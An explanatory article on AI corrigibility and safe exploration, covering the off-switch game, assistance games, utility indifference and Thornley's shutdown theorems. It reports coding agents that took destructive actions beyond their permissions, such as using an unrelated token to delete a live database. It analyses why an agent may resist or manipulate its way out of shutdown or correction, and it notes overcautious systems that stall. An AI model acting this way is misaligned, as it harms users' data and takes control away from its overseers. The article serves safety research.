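# Corrigibility and safe exploration: how an AI system should act when unsure of its objective or environment

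## The problem of acting on an uncertain goal in unfamiliar surroundings

An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when the people responsible for it try to correct it, change it or shut it down. Safe exploration means learning about an unfamiliar environment without causing irreversible damage. Both concern how an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome, should act when it may be wrong about something important.

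Suppose an agent has to free space on a company's server and finds a large store of old files. It is uncertain about its objective because it does not know whether the owner still needs the files. It is also uncertain about its environment, because the command that removes them might damage the company's live database, which may sit on the same storage. The agent can delete the files, ask the owner, or do nothing. Deleting them may destroy something valuable. Doing nothing lets the disk fill up, which can bring the database down. If the agent asks, the owner may be asleep when the disk fills. Even an owner who replies at once may know only that the files are no longer needed, and not whether deleting them would damage the database.

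Something close to this happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent (Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) hit a problem with its credentials while working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes are supposed to be harmless. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of cloud storage. The storage turned out to belong to the live database, and the backups were deleted too. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports an outage of more than thirty hours before the firm had its data back. Most of the detail comes from the founder, Jer Crane. The agent's written "confession" is weak evidence about causes, since a language model will produce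 an explanation on request whether or not it is true.

Other cases separate the two uncertainties more clearly. OpenAI confirmed a handful of file deletions by its model GPT-5.6. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* explains that the model tried to overwrite a variable for a temporary directory and wiped the user's whole home directory. The model was wrong about what its command would do, and nothing in the account suggests that it misunderstood what the user wanted. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* describes a developer who asked the AI to clear one project's cache and lost an entire drive, which TechRadar attributes to a misreading of the request.

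### A model of the agent

The usual model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. At each moment the environment is in some state. For the server, the state includes which files exist, what storage they sit on and which programs depend on them. When the agent acts, the state changes, often partly by chance, and a reward function scores the result. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation the agent may meet. Because the agent seldom knows the state for certain, it ranks actions by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's score multiplied by its probability.

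This example uses invented values and leaves the database aside for now. On the server, freeing the space is worth 10, losing files the owner needs is worth −100, and asking a question is worth −1 because of the time and annoyance involved.

| Action | Owner does not need the files | Owner needs the files |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −100 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 9 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

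If p is the probability that the owner needs the files, deleting has an expected value of 10 − 110p and asking has an expected value of 9 − 10p. Asking is therefore better than deleting when p is above 1 per cent, and better than doing nothing when p is below 90 per cent. This range is wide only because a wrong deletion loses much more than a correct one gains, and asking loses little. If asking reduced the expected value by 10 instead of 1, it would never be the best choice.

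The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it starts with, and its posterior is the set it holds after taking evidence into account. Suppose the prior for "needs the files" is 20 per cent, and the agent then sees that nobody has opened them for two years, which is true of 80 per cent of unneeded files and 10 per cent of needed ones. Bayes' rule gives a posterior of (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 3 per cent. The agent should still ask at this point, but a little more evidence of the same kind would take the probability below 1 per cent, and it would then delete the files without asking. Under Bayes' rule, a possibility with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the agent sees. If the truth is among the possibilities that the agent leaves out or describes wrongly, its model is misspecified, and more evidence may not fix it.

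Regret measures how much less reward an agent collects than a stated comparison policy would have collected. If the comparison policy knows from the start whether the owner needs the files, asking has a regret of 1 either way. Deleting has a regret of 100 if the owner needs the files and 0 if not, while doing nothing has a regret of 0 if the owner needs them and 10 if not. A regret figure is hard to interpret without its comparison policy, because an agent that does badly compared with an all-knowing policy may do well compared with a careful system administrator.

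In this model, uncertainty about the objective is uncertainty about the reward function, while uncertainty about the environment concerns the present state and the effects of actions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes much the same distinction. If designers specify the wrong objective, harm can follow even with perfect learning and infinite data, but an agent with the right objective may still do harm out of ignorance. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its reward covers only the cleaning, which is a fault in the objective, or put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop, because it doesn't know the danger. The paper also describes an intermediate case, in which the designer could judge any particular action correctly but can't practically do so often, as with the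 server's owner and the hundred thousand files.

Uncertainty about the owner's needs can be treated formally as uncertainty about another fact about the world, and some of the designs in this field depend on this. The two still differ in practice. An agent that is wrong about the storage finds out when the database it expected to survive is gone. An agent with the wrong objective may never find out on its own, because it deletes the contracts, sees the space come free as predicted, and collects its reward, so a person has to correct it.

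Designers cannot get an objective right once and then forget about it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists three ways a goal can turn out wrong: the developers specified it badly, the system generalised wrongly from its training examples to new conditions, or the developers' preferences changed after deployment. Careful design beforehand cannot prevent the last of these. For example, files that were useless last month may now be needed as evidence in a lawsuit.

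Most of what an owner wants also goes unstated. Amodei and colleagues observe that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to anything else, so the agent will accept a major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task. It therefore matters whether an agent assumes that unmentioned actions are allowed. Citing OpenAI's own documentation, eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that GPT-5.6 could treat anything not explicitly prohibited as permitted.

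### Exploration and traps

An agent can reduce its uncertainty about the environment by exploring, which means taking actions that do not look best on current information because they may teach it something. Amodei and colleagues mention two common methods. Epsilon-greedy exploration picks a random action some small fraction of the time. R-max treats anything untried as good until experience shows otherwise. Both are reasonable in a video game, where a mistake loses the agent a few points and the next game starts afresh.

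Exploration methods such as epsilon-greedy and R-max fail where there are traps, states from which the agent can never return to good outcomes. Suppose one of ten commands available on a server permanently destroys the database, and an epsilon-greedy agent picks a command at random one time in twenty. Each step then carries a 1 in 200 chance of destroying the database through random choice, and the chance that the database survives a thousand steps is below 1 per cent. An R-max agent may destroy it sooner, since the destructive command looks attractive until the agent tries it. Either agent learns what the command does too late to use the knowledge. Better statistics do not solve the problem, because if nothing the agent can observe distinguishes a harmless command from a destructive one, whichever it tries first could be the destructive one. The agent needs information from somewhere other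 than its own trials, or it must leave both commands alone.

Such information is often easy to get. Amodei and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and point out that very little prior knowledge is enough to decide. The server agent could similarly read the storage provider's documentation or do a dry run that lists what a command would remove. Designers can also forbid known disasters, for example by making a robot helicopter override its learned policy and climb whenever it gets too near the ground. That works if the dangers are few and the designers know them all in advance. Written prohibitions are a weaker safeguard than a hard override. PocketOS, for example, had put explicit safety rules into the agent's configuration, according to a post by Crane on X that Live Science quotes.

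An agent may be unable to tell whether a state is a trap. The PocketOS deletion looked permanent to Crane, who began rebuilding records from payment data, calendars and email until the hosting company, Railway, which keeps separate disaster backups, restored the data. Doing nothing may also be unsafe, though many cautious designs use this "null action" as their fallback. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. A server agent that stops halfway through moving a database poses a similar risk.

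### Corrigibility

Limits on exploration do nothing for an agent whose objective is wrong. For that, somebody has to be able to step in. The literature variously calls this person or group the overseer, principal or operator; on the server it is the owner. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion in its present form. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist, and they set at least these conditions:

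1. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

An agent could obey every stop command and still fail this test. If the server agent reports a successful clean-up without mentioning the folder it lost, it breaks the second condition. If it writes a nightly deletion script that ignores the stop command, it breaks the fourth. The phrase "what its creators regard as" leaves the judgement with the creators, so a corrigible agent cooperates even with a mistaken correction.

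Soares and colleagues want an agent to have no incentive to resist correction, which is a stronger demand than keeping that incentive in check. Suppose the programmers add a penalty for deception to the agent's objective. Soares and colleagues argue that if the agent still gains from misleading the programmers, it has a reason to search for ways of influencing them that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception, and that a system running such a search is already badly designed, even if the search fails. They concentrate on shutdown because it is a crude form of correction and easy to formalise. Shutdown is trivial to arrange for simple programs, but it becomes difficult when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code or talking the programmers out of pressing the button.

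Alongside the 2015 conditions, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) presents a narrower formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. In this formulation, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the competence requirement, an agent that never does anything would be a perfect solution.

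An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Suppose finishing the clean-up is worth V to the server agent, the owner will stop it first with probability q, and disabling the stop command would lower this probability to r. Disabling the command is then worth (q − r) × V, and an agent that maximises expected reward will do it whenever that exceeds the reward it gives up by doing so. The calculation does not depend on what V measures, so it applies to almost any goal that the agent can advance by continuing to run. *ShutdownMod* (2026) still gives this as the theoretical reason to expect a hard problem, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in a note quoted in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*, describes staying in operation as a stepping stone toward almost any other goal. The same logic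 applies to changes to the goal. If an agent that maximises a function U learns that its programmers meant it to maximise a different function, U*, it still rates the proposed correction by U, and by that measure the correction is usually a loss. Soares and colleagues stress that the agent can understand the programmers' mistake and still have reason to keep them from fixing it. How far this argument applies to real systems is in dispute, and Thorstad holds that it supports fears of catastrophe only with substantial further assumptions.

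### Where the two problems meet

Solving one problem does not solve the other. Press accounts of the PocketOS deletion give no sign that the agent resisted anyone. The deletion took nine seconds, and a perfectly corrigible agent that deleted the same storage at the same speed would have done the same damage. An agent with complete knowledge of the server but a mistaken goal will never harm the database by accident, but it may use its knowledge to keep the owner from interrupting it.

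In both problems, the agent should nevertheless act on its model of the goal and the surroundings while allowing for errors in that model. It can be reckless and treat its best guess as settled, or be so cautious that it gets nothing done. In the server example, an agent can become too cautious even when its arithmetic is correct. Asking is better than deleting whenever p exceeds the loss from asking a question divided by the loss from a wrong deletion. If a wrong deletion carries a loss of 100, the threshold is 1 per cent. If the loss is 10,000, the threshold is 0.01 per cent, and an agent that assigns such a loss to every file will ask about nearly every file.

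An AI system can also be too cautious. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) recounts how the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stalled to avoid something like a plastic bag in the wind. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what might use valuable resources repeatedly verifying that it could still shut down. Amodei and colleagues note that an exploring agent may need to take too many actions, or take them too fast, for people to judge each one, so it has to be a good judge of which actions are risky enough to ask about. Thorstad uses the term "safety tax" for the performance lost to a safety measure, and thinks that existing solutions to the shutdown problem make the tax high.

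Researchers have proposed four main ways to design an agent for this situation. The first is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it treats a human's attempt to stop it as information about what the human wants. *The Oversight Game* (2025) traces this idea to the "off-switch game" of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The second is to give the agent preferences that lead it to accept shutdown. One version, utility indifference, adjusts the rewards so that the agent expects to gain nothing by preventing or causing its shutdown. Another, Thornley's incomplete preferences, would require no uncertainty about the goal, according to *The Veto Variable* (2026). The third is to make staying correctable the agent's main aim. This approach draws on Paul Christiano's argument, also summarised in *The Veto Variable*, that training which rewards deference may settle into a stable disposition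 to accept correction. The fourth starts from the environment and restricts what the agent may try without help, for instance to actions from which a trusted policy could recover or that a human has checked.

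## The view that uncertainty about the goal makes an agent accept correction

The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues attribute an agent's incentive to resist shutdown to its fixed reward. They would have the agent aim to satisfy the human's preferences instead of pursuing a specific purpose built into it. The agent would not know exactly what those preferences are, and would treat the human's behaviour as evidence about them.

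Their starting point is that people state their objectives badly. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example about a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. They compare this with an employer who sets the wrong incentives for an employee, but an employee also has desires of their own. With a machine, they argue, the misalignment comes entirely from missing information, because a designer who could write down the right reward function could simply program it in. (This takes for granted that a machine will pursue whatever objective its designers write down.)

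Uncertainty about the reward usually doesn't change what an agent does. An agent that can never learn more about the reward function behaves exactly as it would if the average of the candidate functions were the true one. An off switch changes this, because a person who decides whether to press it reveals something about the reward.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the situation to one decision. A robot has an action in mind that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, at least well enough to choose by it, while the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot moves first and has three options:

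1. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. The result is worth U.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, for a result of U, or switches the robot off, for a result of 0.

The only payoff in the game is the human's utility. The robot gets nothing extra for staying on, and if it is switched off, it loses only whatever good its action would have done.

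Acting at once has an expected value of E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs. Without the human, then, the best the robot can do is max(E[U], 0). A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so the result of waiting is U or 0, whichever is larger, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average, which gives

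E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, even if it is highly confident that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is a case of the standard theorem that free information never has negative value. Here, the information is the human's decision.

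The server agent can take the role of the robot. Suppose deleting the old files is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that consulting the owner has no downside.

| Agent's move | Deletion is good (0.6) | Deletion is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the owner | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting beats deleting by 4 points because the owner prevents a loss of 10 points in 40 per cent of cases. If the agent disabled the stop command, it would give up those 4 points by its own measure. It would still wait if consulting the owner reduced the payoff by 3 points.

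The result depends on the owner stopping the agent for a reason. Suppose a faulty switch turns the agent off 40 per cent of the time, whether or not the deletion is good. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, which is less than the 2 the agent can expect from bypassing the switch and deleting at once. A rational owner also stops the agent 40 per cent of the time, but only when the deletion is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who use lightning as their example of a random shutdown, think earlier work went wrong by treating the human as an ordinary part of the environment, in effect like lightning. On that assumption, the agent can at best be indifferent between waiting and its other options.

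### When the human makes mistakes

Real owners are sometimes wrong. Say the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. A good deletion then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

Deleting at once is still worth 2, so the agent waits only while e is below 0.4. If the owner is wrong three times in ten, waiting is worth 3 and the owner keeps control, but if the owner is wrong half the time, waiting is worth only 1 and the agent deletes without waiting.

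The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the agent would be wrong if it deleted the files without asking. When a good deletion gains as much as a bad one loses, the agent defers as long as the owner is less likely to err than the agent is. An agent that is 95 per cent confident the deletion is good stops deferring to an owner who errs more than 5 per cent of the time. Critics of this view focus on what happens as the agent's confidence grows, a problem they call fully updated deference.

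Human error can also push the agent towards doing nothing. If a bad deletion loses 100 instead of 10, deleting at once is worth −34, and waiting is worth 6 − 46e, where e is the owner's error rate. Once the owner errs more than about 13 per cent of the time, the agent should switch itself off without consulting anyone.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. The human allows an action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the human and β measures how erratic the human is. With β at 10, the human errs about 27 per cent of the time when 10 points are at stake, but only about once in 22,000 decisions when 100 points are at stake. This is a generous assumption about a server's owner, who may not know that a command will reach the live database, and who is no less likely to miss the danger because the database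 is valuable.

If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option, written Δ, is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The term |μ| Pr(C) is what the robot would lose if those overrides were random. The term σ² E[π′] is what it gains because the overrides are informed, and it is zero if the robot is certain about U or if the human's choice does not depend on U. A robot that is certain about U therefore has no reason to wait for a human who might make the wrong decision.

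Sometimes this behaviour is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch. But the same calculation applies to anyone whose judgement the agent rates poorly, including people it has underrated.

Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a version in which the robot first gets a noisy indication of what a customer wants. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what Bayes' rule warrants. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but lowers the value it produces, and the loss is steeper when it has more possible actions. This is because a robot with no idea what the customer wants can't pick a sensible action to propose. On the server, such an agent would present the owner with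 files more or less at random.

"The Off-Switch Game" also acknowledges that its game has only one round and that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

### Several agents

Companies increasingly run several agents at once, and the effect of one agent's decision may depend on what another does. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two robots. Each robot can take one of two actions or ask the human to choose between them. The robots are unsure which of two payoff tables applies, and they believe that the human chooses correctly with some fixed probability. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither robot gains by changing its own strategy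 alone. The game counts as corrigible if its only Nash equilibrium is the one where both robots ask.

Dable-Heath and colleagues imagine two industrial robots that are unsure which of two resources they should process. If each robot has a best action regardless of what the other does under both possible payoff tables, the result resembles the original game, and both robots ask the human when they are unsure enough and the human is reliable enough.

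If one of the possible payoff tables works like rock-paper-scissors, where the best action depends entirely on the other player's, a robot with certain beliefs becomes less inclined to ask as the human becomes more rational. Dable-Heath and colleagues call this counterintuitive and offer no simple explanation. There is still a region where both robots ask, but a designer can't assume that a more rational supervisor will always get more deference.

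They also study a defending agent that faces an adversary, as in network security, where the defender might disrupt critical infrastructure while trying to remove an intruder. Only the defender can consult the human, who has seen the adversary's move. If the human is always right, any doubt about the relevant payoffs gives the defender an incentive to ask. If the human chooses at random, asking is never better than acting alone, as in the server example. The defender never has a reason to ask a human who reliably picks the worse action. These results come from calculating equilibria in small games with stated payoffs. Dable-Heath and colleagues expect less deference when agents have more actions available, and they leave open whether agents could "learn their way" out of the region where they defer.

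### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a special case of what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Most later work uses the name assistance games. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming that the person acts optimally. It has two faults as a way to learn what people want. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might conclude that coffee is valuable and try to get coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because they never show the robot where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

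An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same environment. The game starts with a random draw of a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Both players know the prior over θ, but only the human sees its value. At every step, each player observes the state and chooses an action, and both receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state and a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions. The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, and only its beliefs about θ change during the game.

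The shared reward makes teaching and asking worthwhile, although the definition contains no rule about either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with an example about office supplies. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ somewhere between 0 and 1. First the human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, without further guidance. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples would be the most valuable pair, worth 1.02, but the robot would take them as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 in the first step to gain 4.1 in the second, and a robot that expects this takes one of each as a sign that the human values the two items about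 equally.

In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations chosen to teach it than from demonstrations that simply performed the task optimally. The teacher was an algorithm, and real people may teach less well, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to adapt to the robot in a similar way.

The robot decides whether to ask a question in the same way it decides on any other action. It keeps asking as long as the value of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking, as the server agent did when it was unsure whether the owner needed the files. The same comparison can lead the agent to start with work that is useful under every θ it considers plausible, such as emptying a cache, and leave the contracts alone until it knows more.

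Finding the best pair of policies is hard, even though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. Their calculation also assumes that the two players can agree on their policies in advance, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the complexity by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human already has all the relevant information. It also drops the assumption that the human is rational. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that, even with a shared reward, the assistant can gain by interfering with what can be observed if the human errs in the noisy way the off-switch paper assumes.

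### AssistanceZero

Researchers had long tested assistance games mainly on toy problems with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) instead used the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. The building area is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air, so there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1. The assistant can't ask questions in words, so it has to infer the plan from what the person builds and breaks.

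PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from reward, did badly. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues got the best PPO assistant to build 7 per cent of the house, partly by rewarding it only for its own blocks. They warn that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant may earn more reward by keeping the human from acting so that it can place the blocks itself.

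AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing an action. It builds on AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by simulating sequences of moves. AlphaZero must be given the rules and the score, but an assistant is not given the plan or the person's next action, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict which block belongs in each location and what the person will do. It then uses those predictions to search for an action. Paired with the same simulated human as the PPO assistants, it built 27 per cent of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

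Laidlaw and colleagues then compared it with two assistants trained in ways that resemble the training of language models. One learned to predict human building moves, much as a coding tool predicts the next line. The other received further training to imitate a human expert assistant. This comparison used a different, more realistic simulated human.

| Assistant | Part of house built by assistant | Human building actions | House completed |
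|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | 90.0% |
| Prediction only | 2.3% | 240 | 89.8% |
| Imitation of an expert | 2.9% | 241 | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 92.6% |

The gap is large, but the imitating assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not fully compare assistance games with the method they are supposed to improve on, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. They explain that people would find it hard to rate a single Minecraft move, such as a step to the left.

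Sixteen people also built houses with the assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human, and they needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero would break the other wrong ones as well. The assistant treated the correction as evidence about the plan, as the theory predicts. But nobody tried to switch it off, and the game gave it no way to prevent a correction, so the study tests learning from correction much more directly than acceptance of shutdown.

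Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight simulated humans, and the choice mattered a good deal. Those that played close to optimally predicted real players' actions poorly and produced the worst assistants. The most useful one combined planning with imitation of five recorded players. The off-switch theorem assumes a rational human, but that assumption did not describe people well even in a building game where they could see the plan.

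### Tests since AssistanceZero

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a game that a human and an assistant play many times, in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. It presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this case. Its measure, assistance regret, compares the reward the pair collects with what the best joint policies in hindsight would have collected, so it counts failures of coordination as well as mistakes by the assistant.

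*The Oversight Game* extends the off-switch setting to repeated play. At each step, the agent decides whether to act or ask, and the overseer decides whether to trust it or step in. In a grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and the overseer learned to step in there, and the pair finished the task without any safety violations. Training also reduced safety violations in a second test, where two language models played the agent and the human on tasks with incomplete instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Deference in these experiments depends on the penalties the designers set for violations and for asking, so the results are only indirect evidence about uncertainty over human preferences.

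Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training language models directly in assistance games. Chat messages would be the actions, and a written description of the user's task would replace θ. One model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task was done. An assistant trained this way should have a reason to ask about an ambiguous request, because the judge would score the whole conversation against a task the assistant isn't shown at the start.

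*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) sets up similar conversational games. Like the server agent above, the assistant decides whether to ask a question by estimating how much the answer would improve the outcome. This estimate requires a model of how users reply. The simulated users in the benchmark follow a different model from the assistant's, so the assistant has to cope with some error in its model of the user.

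## The view that accepting shutdown must be built into an agent's preferences

An agent in an assistance game accepts correction because it expects the human's decision to lead to a better outcome. Soares and colleagues do not think this is enough, because the designers still have to tell the agent how to find out what people want, and they may get that wrong. Suppose they tell it to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, and assume they can correct any alarming behaviour by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would be uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about whether to maximise satisfaction. It would therefore have a reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging them.

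Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto argues in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the off-switch game assumes an agent that already aims at the human's utility, and that nobody knows how to guarantee this. Researchers who take this view want an agent to accept shutdown whatever it believes about human values, even if its goal is completely wrong.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) describes this as a third line of defence. The first is an agent that always does what people want, and the second is an agent with a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. Both depend on complicated human preferences. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not. Thornley hopes a simpler condition will be easier to train.

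### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues reduce the problem to a shutdown button and five conditions on the agent's utility function:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It creates other agents and subsystems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
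5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious design gives the agent its normal goal until someone presses the button, and a separate shutdown goal after that. Say that finishing the clean-up is worth 10 to the server agent and shutting down safely is worth 1. The agent then loses 9 if the owner presses the button, so it has a reason to prevent the press. If the designers raise the value of shutting down to 20, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed. An agent that can't reach the button might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it. A value of exactly 10 would work only until the agent's prospects changed. If it won the lottery, for example, it would have more to lose from shutdown.

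Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the value of shutdown as the agent's prospects change. In the variation that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes an action a, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. U_N is its normal utility function and U_S rewards shutting down. The combined function is

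U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does,

where the compensating term is

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The term gives the agent a bonus for shutting down, equal to the difference between the value it expects from carrying on and the value it expects from shutting down. In the server example the bonus is 10 − 1, or 9, so shutting down is also worth 10. Once the owner presses the button, the agent can't change the bonus, and it does best by shutting down properly. If disabling the button beforehand took effort worth 0.1, finishing would be worth 9.9 and the bonus would fall to 8.9. The agent would then expect 9.9 whether it finished or shut down, which is less than 10, so it leaves the button alone.

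But by the same arithmetic, the agent won't give up even 0.1 to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing a deletion script, and a version that obeys the stop command takes 0.1 more effort than one that ignores it. Finishing is worth 9.9 with the careful version and 10 with the careless one. If the owner presses the button and the careless script carries on deleting files, the shutdown might be worth −50, but the compensating term rises to 60 and the total is still 10. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent prefers even the smallest gain on its normal goal to preserving its shutdown behaviour, however low the result scores on U_S.

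The formula also rewards what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Before the agent knows whether the button will be pressed, it picks the action with the highest E[U_N | not pressed; a], which is how well it expects to do given that nobody presses the button. Suppose its goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin scores 5. Building an arm that presses the button on tails scores 10, because the button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The agent acts as if committing to shut down after tails could prevent tails. A more capable agent might take extreme gambles and arrange to be shut down in all but the best outcomes. It would also have an incentive to interfere with programmers who were likely to press the button after a good outcome.

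Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second fault. They find the first harder to fix, because an agent that acts exactly like a normal maximiser until someone presses the button can't also make sacrifices to keep the button working. The fourth and fifth conditions therefore conflict unless someone can specify how much effort the agent should put into preserving its shutdown behaviour.

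Accounts of Armstrong's original version differ. According to the 2015 paper, it keeps the agent from neglecting the button but still makes the agent act on false beliefs, for instance by taking bad gambles. Thornley writes that Armstrong's agents, like those in a later design by Koen Holtman, behave as if they were certain never to be shut down, and so have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command. Holtman's 2019 design adds a safety layer to a utility maximiser, with a term that cancels whatever the agent would gain or lose from a change of goal. Holtman claims that the agent does have an incentive to protect key parts of this layer, provided nothing in its surroundings is strong enough to break the layer.

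### Thornley's theorems

The 2015 results apply to agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. In the setting of the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing, or try to cause it, and its choice affects only the probability that someone presses the button. Thornley shows that an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers to shut down will try to cause it. The proof assumes that the agent:

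- ranks any two options the same way whatever else is available;
- thinks at least one step ahead;
- does not object to tampering as such;
- does not care how probability is divided among outcomes that it ranks equally;
- has consistent rankings, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C;
- prefers a better chance of an outcome that it prefers.

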